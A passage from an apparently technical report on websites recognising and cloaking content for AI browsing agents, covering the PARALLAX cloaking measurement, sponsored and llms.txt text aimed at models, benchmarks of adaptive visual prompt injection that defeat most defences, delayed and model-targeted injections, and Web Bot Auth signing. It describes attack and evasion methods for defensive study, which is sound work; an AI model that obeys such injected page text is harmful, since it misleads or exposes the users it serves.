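
Identical texts score 0, and texts with no five-word phrase in common score 1. The displacement of an agent's copy P is then

Δ = min[δ(C₁, P), δ(C₂, P)] − δ(C₁, C₂)

where C₁ and C₂ are the first and last Chrome copies. The formula takes whichever Chrome copy is more similar to P, then subtracts the page's own change.

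Suppose each copy of a page at the headphone shop contains 100 five-word phrases, and a panel of recent reviews changes between visits:

| Copies | Phrases in both | Phrases in either | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and last Chrome copies | 95 | 105 | 0.095 |
| First Chrome copy and agent's copy | 80 | 120 | 0.333 |
| Last Chrome copy and agent's copy | 84 | 116 | 0.276 |

The displacement is 0.276 − 0.095 = 0.181, well above the main test's threshold of 0.05, so PARALLAX flags the page as altered. If the agent's copy had shared 94 phrases with the last Chrome copy, the displacement would have been only 0.018, and the reviews would have been enough to explain the difference.

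Displacement is poor at detecting short additions to long pages. PARALLAX therefore also counts the words in sentences that appear in the agent's copy but in neither Chrome copy, and subtracts the average number of words that each Chrome copy adds to the other. For example, if the agent's copy has one new 30-word sentence and the Chrome copies add 6 and 4 words to each other, the excess is 30 − 5 = 25 words. The count includes text that people don't normally see, such as HTML comments, image descriptions and invisible Unicode characters.

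### Setting the thresholds

The third Chrome copy came from the same browser as the other two, so any alarm it raises is false. Chen, Chen and Karray set the thresholds so that this copy would trigger an alarm on at most 1% of sites. They chose the thresholds using half the sites and tested them on the other half. Pages that change a lot can have higher thresholds than stable pages. In the main test, the threshold for added text ranged from 8 to 16 words.

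With these thresholds, the third Chrome copy raised an alarm on 0.9% of sites. Without them, a simple check for any difference from the first Chrome copy flagged the third copy on 7.2% of sites and the AI identities on 7.7–8.9%. Nearly all of the simple check's alarms for AI identities would therefore have occurred with Chrome too, but someone relying on it might have reported that about 8% of sites cloak their content from AI.

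PARALLAX records a refusal when an identity receives an error, a challenge, a block page or no response within 25 seconds, provided all three Chrome requests succeeded.

### The planted-page test

To find out how many real changes PARALLAX would catch, Chen, Chen and Karray planted some. They took the texts of 40 pages and made 36 altered versions of each, which their server sent only to AI identities. With an unaltered version of each, this made 1,480 pages. The alterations were of three kinds:

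- **Removal:** a tenth of the text, half of it, or everything after the first paragraph.
- **Replacement:** the digits, one paragraph or the whole article.
- **Addition:** 12, 60 or 300 words, either neutral or addressed to an AI system, in each of five places, such as the visible text or an HTML comment.

Every page also had a changing headline and timestamp. PARALLAX detected 97% of the planted changes and raised no alarms on pages without them. Using displacement alone lowered recall to 25%, because most of the planted changes were additions. Using only one Chrome copy for comparison lowered recall to 77%.

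PARALLAX did worst on small removals, detecting 42% of them. It detected every planted text addressed to an AI system, but the researchers had written those texts with the same kinds of phrases that PARALLAX uses to label such text. This result is therefore good evidence that PARALLAX detects added text, but weaker evidence that it correctly identifies the text's purpose.

### Refusals depend largely on the name

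Chen, Chen and Karray ran PARALLAX in October 2026 on a list of the 10,000 most popular web domains. After they removed domains without a usable page and merged related ones, 4,705 sites remained. They tested the homepage and up to two other pages on each, from a university network:

| Identity | Sites that refused it | Sites that altered a page |
|---|---|---|
| Third Chrome copy | 0.2% | 0.9% |
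| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Invented research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| Headless Chrome | 18.6% | 2.0% |
| Perplexity-User | 20.3% | 3.4% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| Python library | 23.1% | 2.6% |
| GPTBot | 26.2% | 4.3% |
| ClaudeBot | 27.8% | 4.1% |

About one site in five refused ChatGPT-User while admitting Chrome from the same address, with the same TLS fingerprint, within about a minute. Sites refused the invented bot much less often, so they were mostly reacting to names they recognized. They also refused requests that named Googlebot or headless Chrome about as often as requests that named AI assistants, which means most of these rules do not single out AI.

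Cloudflare and Akamai, two content delivery networks (CDNs), which answer requests on behalf of many websites, serve 49% of the sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals of AI identities. Of the sites behind Cloudflare, 27% refused ChatGPT-User and 0.9% refused the invented bot, which suggests blocking based on known names. Of those behind Akamai, 45% refused ChatGPT-User and 32% refused the invented bot, which suggests broader blocking of bots.

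Refusal rates also varied with the visitor's network and the site's popularity. On a sample of homepages, 16.0% of sites refused ChatGPT-User from a home connection and 11.9% from an Australian data centre. Among 2,047 less popular sites, 7.8–10.9% refused the three assistants' fetching programs. The one-in-five figure therefore applies to popular sites visited from one university.

A site's robots.txt file was a poor predictor of whether the site would serve these fetching programs. Sites that did not disallow the programs accounted for 88% of refusals, and 62% of the sites that did disallow them still served them.

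Sites refused some visitors because of the software they used, as well as the name they gave. The researchers compared different kinds of software with a full Chrome browser on 1,028 sites. Software that called itself Chrome but only downloaded pages was refused on 10.4% of these sites, and headless Chromium that called itself Chrome was refused on 12.9%. A full browser that called itself ChatGPT-User was refused on 19.3%. An agent that uses a browser's name but poor automation software can therefore still lose access to about a tenth of popular sites.

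### Anthropic's own fetcher

PARALLAX can use the name Claude-User but cannot send requests from Anthropic's network. Anthropic's own fetcher uses the same name but sends its requests from addresses that the company publishes, so a site can check whether a request under that name came from Anthropic.

Chen, Chen and Karray asked the real program to retrieve 326 pages, including 180 that sites had refused to serve to PARALLAX's imitation. It retrieved 77% of those 180 and skipped another 14% because of robots.txt or another opt-out. Sites blocked only 2%. Most of the original refusals were therefore aimed at a visitor that could not prove it was Claude. The real program also uses different software from the imitation, so the address may not explain the whole improvement. The researchers did not test other companies' programs this way.

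Sites have a practical reason not to trust a crawler by its name alone. Rijo (2026) reports in *Scanners posing as ClaudeBot hunt credential files from 824 addresses* that scanners looking for files of passwords and keys had used the names of ClaudeBot and 12 other AI crawlers.

Agents that honestly identify themselves as AI are refused more often. In the sample tested from the university, 61% of these refusals disappeared when the same software identified itself as Chrome.

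### Altered pages and text written for AI

ChatGPT-User received an altered page on 4.6% of sites, but much of this had little to do with AI, since the invented bot also received one on 2.9%. The AI identities differed from the invented bot by only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points. Part of that difference came from sites that build the finished page on their server for known crawlers, which may not run scripts, and send browsers a nearly empty page with scripts to fill it.

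The alterations were real and mostly lasting. When the researchers fetched the flagged pages again four to five days later, 90% of the alterations for AI identities reappeared. The third Chrome copy had raised false alarms on 41 pages, and it did so again on only 5 of them.

The researchers used a language model to look for text intended for AI systems among the passages that only the AI identities had received. It marked passages on 177 sites, but most of these passages were block notices and sign-in prompts. The researchers then read the marked passages and any others that mentioned subjects such as AI, agents or sponsorship.

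Chen, Chen and Karray confirmed four sites that served text addressed to AI systems but did not serve it to browsers. Two served documentation written for coding agents, and one added an introduction for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, served every AI identity a bank's sponsored text on all three pages tested, while Googlebot and ordinary browsers received the usual pages. They do not name the publisher, but they match the case to Schmalbach's report about TIME. By their descriptions, none of the four sites tried to take control of an agent the way Zychlinski's attack does.

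PARALLAX also has a list of phrases typical of prompt injections and attempts to influence AI answers. The list matched text on 77 sites, but 76 of them served the same text to browsers. It missed three of the four sites with text written only for AI, and the researchers found those three by reading. Documentation for a coding agent need not tell the agent to ignore anything, so it may contain no suspicious phrase to match.

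Of the 6,648 domains that returned a page, 17% published llms.txt, a file that describes a site to language models. On about 70 sites, the file included instructions for models on how to describe the site, which sources to prefer or which products to recommend. Anyone can open the file, so it does not count as cloaking in a comparison of what agents and browsers are served, although few users would think to read it.

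These open instructions had a modest effect. Six language models answered questions about the sites with and without the instruction. Their answers agreed with the instruction 56.9% of the time when it was present and 50.0% when it was absent. Warning the models that the content was untrusted left the difference almost unchanged, at 6.7 percentage points.

### Whether a different page changes the answer

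An altered page matters to the user only if it changes what the agent reports. Chen, Chen and Karray gave the six models 331 altered pages and 38 refusals, and asked them to summarize each one and say what the site offered. Another model judged whether the responses would give a user materially different information.

Answers based on two Chrome copies of the same page differed materially in up to 25% of cases, depending on the model and the type of page. With this background rate subtracted, shortened pages changed the answer in 61–78% of cases, replaced text in 31–60%, and refusals in 83–100%. The rate for refusals was high because the model had only a block page to work from.

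A real agent might recognise the refusal and look elsewhere, so the last figure probably overstates the harm. The six models tested were open, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and did not include the leading commercial agents. A second judge agreed with the first in 88% of comparisons and also found an effect for every model and every type of change.

### What the comparison cannot detect

PARALLAX reads text, so it misses a changed image or link if the words remain the same. The researchers say it also misses a price change that leaves the text unchanged, as when the price is part of a picture. By their formula, it would probably miss some changes to written prices too. Suppose a 400-word page shows people a price of $39 and agents $59. The page has 396 five-word phrases, and the new price changes five of them. The difference is 1 − 391/401, or about 0.025, which is below the threshold of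 0.05. The count of added words would not catch the change either if the rest of the sentence were the same.

PARALLAX also cannot retrieve pages that a site reserves for verified agents, because it cannot use a vendor's addresses or signature. The test with Anthropic's fetcher provides only limited evidence about such pages. The measured rate of altered pages could therefore be too low, although the refusal rate is probably too high for verified agents.

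The test also doesn't cover behaviour over time. PARALLAX requests a page and leaves without typing, clicking or scrolling, so it would miss a site that identified agents by their behaviour, as FP-Agent does, and changed its content only later in the visit. The test excludes login, cart and search pages, where an agent does much of its work.

In the main test, PARALLAX did not run the pages' scripts, so it could not trigger cloaking code that runs in the browser, like the code *CrawlPhish* found on phishing sites. PARALLAX used real browsers on a subset of 2,000 sites, but with only four of the 15 identities.

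The findings apply most directly to programs that announce themselves. Many browsing agents use an ordinary browser's user-agent string. A site that recognised them by automation properties or typing patterns might well respond the same way to every user-agent name in this experiment. Attackers are also unlikely to be found on popular websites. A hostile site could notice that one address had used 15 names within about a minute and serve the harmless page to all of them.

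Chen, Chen and Karray suggest that AI search services fetch each page a second time as a browser and flag any text that appears only in the copy served to the AI service. The operator of a browsing agent could make the same comparison using the page saved in the agent-side log. The comparison browser would need a different IP address and no shared cookies, or the site might connect the two visits. The operator would also need at least two browser copies to measure how much the page normally changes between visits. This method would suit a public résumé or product page. If a page depends on the agent's login, cart or earlier clicks, the operator would have to repeat those steps in the comparison browser, and repeating a purchase or a message could have consequences.

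## What matching known patterns misses

Comparing two copies of a page can reveal differences that no signature describes. Operators will not do this for every page, so detection must often rely on the agent-side log alone.

### What each technique leaves in the log

The table assumes a full log, with saved pages, network traffic, the agent's actions and data from an instrumented browser. "None" means that this part of the log would look the same if the site had not used the technique.

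| Technique | Page content | Network requests | Script execution trace | Action log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server checks the address, TLS handshake or headers | None | None | None | None |
| Server times the agent's requests | None | None | None | None |
| Script tests for automation | The script's code | Any results it sends | The properties it reads | None |
| Script draws a canvas image | The script's code | Any results it sends | Drawing and extraction calls | None |
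| Script records behaviour | The script's code | Batches of events | Listener calls | None |
| Hidden text asks for the agent's name | The hidden text | A request with the name | None | The agent's decision to send it |
| Verification page asks preference questions | The questions | The answers | None | The agent's choices |
| Server sends agents a different page | The page itself, but no sign that others received another | None | None | Any unusual action the page provokes |

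Suppose the headphone shop's server recognises an agent from its ClientHello and sends it page P, while everyone else receives page Q. The log contains P and an ordinary ClientHello, as it would if the shop sent P to everybody:

Pr(log | P for agents only) = Pr(log | P for everyone)

A detector has to choose between these explanations by how well each fits the log. Both fit equally well, so a better detector would not help. A detector can still flag P if the page contains hidden instructions or asks for a password, but it has no reason to do so if the page is an ordinary product listing with a higher price.

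Chen, Chen and Karray list six ways a site can treat an agent differently. The site can refuse the visit, shorten the page, replace it, add to it, send a version already built on the server, or include text addressed to the model. They say an agent can notice only the refusal.

### How many alarms would be correct

PARALLAX's results allow a rough estimate of a detector's precision. Chen, Chen and Karray found that 4 of 4,705 sites served text written for AI systems to agents alone. Their comparison also raised false alarms on 0.9% of sites when the third copy came from ordinary Chrome. A detector that caught all 4 sites and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the other 4,701 would raise about 42 false alarms, so only 4 of its 46 flags, or about 9%, would be correct. Missing any of the 4 would lower that share.

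The general formula is

precision = πr ÷ [πr + (1 − π)f]

where π is the base rate (the share of sites that use the technique), r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate. With perfect recall and the same false-alarm rate, the results for 100,000 sites would be:

| Base rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 900 | 1.1% |
| 0.085% (4 in 4,705) | 85 | 899 | 8.6% |
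| 0.5% | 500 | 896 | 36% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 891 | 53% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 855 | 85% |

The same detector is therefore much more useful on a selected group of sites. An operator could run it only on pages that users have complained about, or where the agent did something unexpected, because the base rate there is probably higher.

Rechecking flagged pages later also reduces false alarms. When Chen, Chen and Karray rechecked them after several days, only 5 of the 41 false alarms recurred. At that rate, a second check would reduce the 42 false alarms to about 5. At least three of the four real cases would remain, since three appeared in both later rounds, and precision would rise to around 40%.

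These calculations count only false alarms from pages that change by themselves. Many sites also serve bots a different page, usually for ordinary technical reasons. ChatGPT-User received an altered page on 4.6% of sites, or about 216, and at most 4 of those had text written only for AI. An operator looking for such text would find it in fewer than 2% of the alarms.

### Hostile and defensive fingerprinting

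None of those four sites tried to take control of an agent, so if the scan is judged as a search for attacks, all its alarms were false.

Gundelach and colleagues found that 46% of popular sites used at least one property whose only purpose is to detect automation. Suppose 10 of 10,000 popular sites were hostile and all 10 tested for automation this way. A detector that identified every such test correctly would flag about 4,600 sites, of which about 0.2% would be hostile. More accurate matching could not raise that share, because the detector already makes no matching errors and a fraud check can make the same calls as an attacker.

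Cloaking does not prove hostility either. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft internet standard for identifying bots, includes "Providing different content to bots" in its list of uses.

The operator could record known techniques separately from signs of harm, such as a request for a stored secret, and then investigate the few visits that show both. This would avoid calling every fraud check an attack.

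### Renamed scripts, reworded probes and delayed triggers

Someone who knows a signature can often avoid it easily. A site can move a script to a new address or bundle the fingerprinting code with its other code in a single file. If the headphone shop bundled a.js with its chart script, which calls `save`, the combined script would fail the canvas rule's third condition and the rule would miss it.

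*ByteDefender*, the detector described in *Byte by Byte* (2025), reduces this dependence on names and files. It examines bytecode, the instructions that Chrome's V8 engine translates JavaScript into, and can classify each function separately. It doesn't use the script's address, so moving the script makes no difference. Bundling should matter less too, since the functions remain separate.

Obfuscation still made whole scripts harder for ByteDefender to classify, partly because script loading order and the functions V8 compiles vary between visits. Training on several styles of obfuscation helped.

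Probes written in ordinary language are easier to vary. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested prompt-injection detectors on attacks against web agents. Some detectors caught explicit instructions and visible changes to images with moderate to high accuracy, but they largely failed when the attack contained no explicit instruction or changed an image imperceptibly. A fingerprinting question such as "Choose one African animal" is similarly hard to detect because it reads like part of a normal page and does not tell the agent to abandon its task.

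A site can also delay the test or the attack until the agent clicks, signs in or opens a later page, so a detector that examines only the first page would find nothing. Attackers who identify models by their behaviour have a further reason to wait, because the classifier in *Known By Their Actions* became more accurate as it recorded more events. The study also points out that once a site has identified the model, it can send an injection only to visitors that use that model. An auditor whose agent runs on a different model would not receive the injection, even after the same clicks on the same page.

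### Tests against attackers who adapt

No one has tested detectors of agent fingerprinting against adaptive attackers, who change their approach in response to the defence. The nearest evidence comes from tests of prompt-injection defences against such attackers.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues built 360 test pages from screenshots of ten real websites for *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026). To each page they added a pop-up that resembled a routine notice. The harmful destination of its button appeared in the HTML but not on the screen. The attack succeeded if the agent downloaded a file, typed into a false sign-in page or granted a permission before the defence raised an alarm.

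The attacker knew how the defence worked but had no access to its internal parameters. A language model revised the pop-up for up to ten rounds, using the defence's responses. The defences included content detectors, guards that check each proposed action against the user's task, and warnings in the agent's prompt. The attacks' average success rate was 91.87% across 10 defence configurations for agents that receive only screenshots, and 91.99% across 11 for agents that also receive a list of page elements. Attacks that succeeded on one agent also transferred to others without further revision.

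*WARD* (2026) reports a better result for its own guard, which reads the page's HTML, a screenshot and the user's task. It describes the guard as robust to adaptive attacks, including those from a separate testing framework that differed from the guard's training data in subject, task and method. Zhang and colleagues discuss WARD among the defences their benchmark covers.

The two findings may be compatible. If Zhang and colleagues' average weights the 11 configurations equally, attacks on one of them could have succeeded as little as 12% of the time, provided they always succeeded on the other ten. The high average therefore shows that a typical defence failed, but not that every defence did.

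The method gives the attacker the defence's explanation or full response after each failed attempt, which a hostile site may not have. If an operator runs a private detector, the site can observe only how the agent behaved. But an attacker who can install the same product can test attacks at leisure, and anyone can read published signatures.

A fingerprinter may not need such a search. A reworded injection must still influence the agent, but a fingerprinter can move a check from a script to the server, where the operator's detector cannot observe it. This works only for signals the server receives anyway, such as the address, headers and timing of requests. A site that needs pointer movements or browser properties still has to collect them on the page.

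### What carries over from the sites' own classifiers

Accuracy figures for a site's classifier say nothing about how often an operator would notice the fingerprinting.

In *Known By Their Actions*, random delays and a new prompt weakened the original classifier until the researchers retrained it. This pattern probably carries over to detecting fingerprinting. A detector trained on last year's fingerprinting scripts could weaken in the same way and recover when retrained on new examples.

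Sites can get those examples more easily than operators can. A site can run popular agents itself and label every visit. It can also use visits that match no known model to decide what to collect next. An operator can run known fingerprinting libraries, but a hostile site does not label its pages, and a server-side check leaves no trace to learn from. We therefore can't infer much about how quickly an operator could retrain from how quickly a site can.

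### The case for signatures

Signatures still have practical advantages. They need little computing power, and an analyst can see exactly which call or phrase caused an alarm, whereas a learned detector may provide only a score.

Carefully written rules can also be precise. *Beyond the Crawl* (2025) notes that researchers widely use the canvas rule because it produces very few false positives. A false positive here is a site wrongly identified as using canvas fingerprinting, and most of the sites the rule identifies may use it for harmless purposes.

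Signatures stay effective for longer than one might expect because fingerprinting code is reused. Many sites buy the same bot-detection service or copy the same library, and old checks, such as the one for PhantomJS, stay in use. An attacker who uses a common tool unchanged may leave a pattern the operator already knows.

When a researcher describes a new technique, an operator who has saved logs can search earlier visits for it and find out which users it affected. The search can only find techniques that show up in the records the operator kept. If nothing matches, the log contains no known pattern, but the site may still have fingerprinted the agent.

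### Uniform agent configurations

The alternatives to signatures address different parts of the problem:

| Measure | Makes the agent harder to recognise | Reveals agent-targeted cloaking | Limits harm if an attack gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform configuration | Partly | No | No |
| Second fetch | No | On public pages | No |
| Limits on disclosure | Partly | No | Yes |
| Signed identity | No, it makes recognition certain | No | No |

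A uniform configuration gives every copy of an agent the same screen size, fonts, language and other settings, which makes it harder to tell one user's agent from another's. It can also make the product easier to recognise, as ChatGPT Agent's distinctive screen size did in Fayolle and colleagues' tests. To avoid this, the settings would have to match those of many people's browsers. They would also have to be true, because invented values can contradict other properties.

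Uniform behaviour is harder to achieve. *Known By Their Actions* came close to testing it by giving every model the same step-by-step browsing instructions. This worked only until the site retrained its classifier. A classifier trained on visits with both the original and the new instructions scored 0.89 on visits with the original instructions and 0.91 on visits with the new ones, so the site would not need to know which instructions an agent had received.

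### Fetching the page again

A second fetch under another identity is the only measure in the table that can reveal a decision made entirely on the server. Chen, Chen and Karray consider PARALLAX's 18 requests per page suitable for periodic audits but not for continuous monitoring. An operator who checks only one agent's copy of a public page needs far fewer requests and, until the page changes, could reuse the result for other users who visit it. Second fetches still add to websites' traffic.

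The operator should compare the content served for different requested formats as well as for different client names. A client that identified itself as Chrome but asked for Markdown received altered content on 6.2% of sites, more than any other identity in the main test. On 19 sites, the Markdown version included text addressed to AI systems. Most of this text pointed to an index for AI readers or explained that the version was for AI, but three sites tried to influence the model. Two documentation sites told the model to trust the page over its training, and one company's site told assistants how to describe the company. An agent that asks for Markdown reveals something about itself even if it doesn't give a name. Its user would normally see the HTML version, not the Markdown the agent received.

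### Limiting what the agent discloses

An operator can reduce the harm from undetected fingerprinting by limiting what the agent knows and may send. In Zychlinski's documentation test, an agent without access to the secret key could not have revealed it, however convincing the page was. Such limits also restrict what the agent can do for its user. For example, it cannot sign in for them without a password.

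The same principle applies to identity. In the commentary *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, digital identity specialist Flanagan (2026) distinguishes the software's identity from its authority to act and from its user's identity. A shop may need proof that an agent is allowed to spend $50, but it doesn't necessarily need to know who gave that permission or why.

Flanagan's main concern is correlation, in which several services combine what they know about one person. An agent could reveal more than ordinary browsing does if it passes on the user's purpose and constraints. Flanagan gives the example of a flight that has to suit a medical condition, stay under a price limit and get someone to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline needs only part of this information. The operator could therefore send each site only what it needs for its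 part of the task and avoid using the same identifier everywhere.

Websites have reasons to want more information about an agent's user. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes agents as intermediaries that hide the user from the site. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that Cloudflare now offers a "Hashed User ID", which lets a site act against one abusive account without blocking everyone who uses the same agent. The identifier also lets the site recognise one user behind a shared agent, and if several sites received the same identifier, they could link that person's visits.

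### How Web Bot Auth signs a request

Web Bot Auth is a protocol that lets an agent prove which service sent a request. It replaces an unverified name with a digital signature. Meunier and Major specify it in their draft standard, and a signed visit to the headphone shop would work as follows:

1. The agent's operator creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes on its own website.
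2. For each request, the agent assembles a short message, m. This includes the shop's domain or the full address of the page, the address of the published key, the times at which the signature was created and will expire, and an identifier for the key.
3. The agent computes a signature, s = Sign(private key, m), and sends it in the `Signature` header. Two other headers, `Signature-Input` and `Signature-Agent`, state what the signature covers and where the shop can find the public key.
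4. The shop obtains the public key, reconstructs m from the request and runs Verify(public key, m, s). The check succeeds only if someone with the private key signed that message.

The shop can save the public key for later visits. Content delivery networks such as Cloudflare can also do the checking for many sites.

A valid signature proves only that a holder of the published key signed the message m. According to Meunier and Major, it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether the user authorised the request. A missing signature proves even less, because most people's browsers and many bots do not sign their requests.

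Anyone who captures a signature may be able to reuse it before it expires. If it covers only the shop's domain, it works for any page on that domain but not on other domains. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no longer than 24 hours. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare suggests about one minute. The protocol has no way to revoke a stolen key immediately. The operator can remove the key from its website, but other sites may keep accepting it until they refresh their saved copies.

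Patton (2025), a Cloudflare engineer, wrote in October that the signatures might not be secure enough for this purpose and proposed tying each one to its TLS connection. That would stop someone from reusing a captured signature over another connection.

### The protocol's status in late 2026

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group that October. The group adopted Meunier and Major's draft on September 1, 2026. The draft is unfinished, but companies are already using it.

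Lee's *The age of agents* announced Cloudflare's category for signed agents in August 2025. The first members were ChatGPT agent, the open-source agent Goose, and the remote browser services Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Visa and Mastercard also use the protocol to authenticate shopping agents, according to Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*.

Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* explains that only some of Google's agents use the protocol, and that those agents do not yet sign every request. A site that rejected every unsigned request under Google's name would therefore turn away some of Google's own agents. Google advises sites to continue checking IP addresses, domain records and user-agent strings.

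### More access, less anonymity

Signing could help an agent get past sites that block unverified bots. The best available evidence comes from Anthropic's fetcher, which retrieved 77% of the pages that had refused PARALLAX's imitation of it. It retrieved 90% of such pages behind Akamai and 80% of those behind Cloudflare. Sites could verify this fetcher by its network address, so the result supports verifiable identity in general but does not measure the effect of a signature. Chen, Chen and Karray argue that signatures would extend the benefit to operators without their own published address ranges.

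A hostile site can read the same signature and serve its malicious page only to a verified agent. Without the signature, the site would have to guess from browser properties or behaviour, and might show that page to a person by mistake. Security crawlers and investigators cannot imitate the agent without its private key, so they would receive the harmless version.

Meunier and Major acknowledge that the protocol "reduces anonymity". They advise against tying a key to an individual person, but write that "this is not the right choice of protocol" for an agent that does not want to identify itself.

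How much a signature reveals depends on who shares the key. Rijo reports in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for running agents, signs browser traffic with one key for the whole service and plans separate keys for its customers. The shared key identifies the platform. A customer's key would also reveal whose agent it was, or at least that the same customer had returned. Neither kind of key necessarily identifies the language model, though a site could infer the model if the key belongs to a product that always uses the same one.

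An operator does not have to sign every request. Under the draft, a site can refuse an unsigned visitor and ask for a signature, so an agent could visit unfamiliar sites unsigned and identify itself only to sites on a trusted list. The decision to sign should depend on the list, since a hostile site can also ask for a signature.

The operator can also test for cloaking by requesting the same public page with and without a signature from its key, using the same browser and network. It can repeat both requests to allow for ordinary changes to the page. This would reveal a site that changes its content in response to the signature, but not one that recognises the agent equally well without it.
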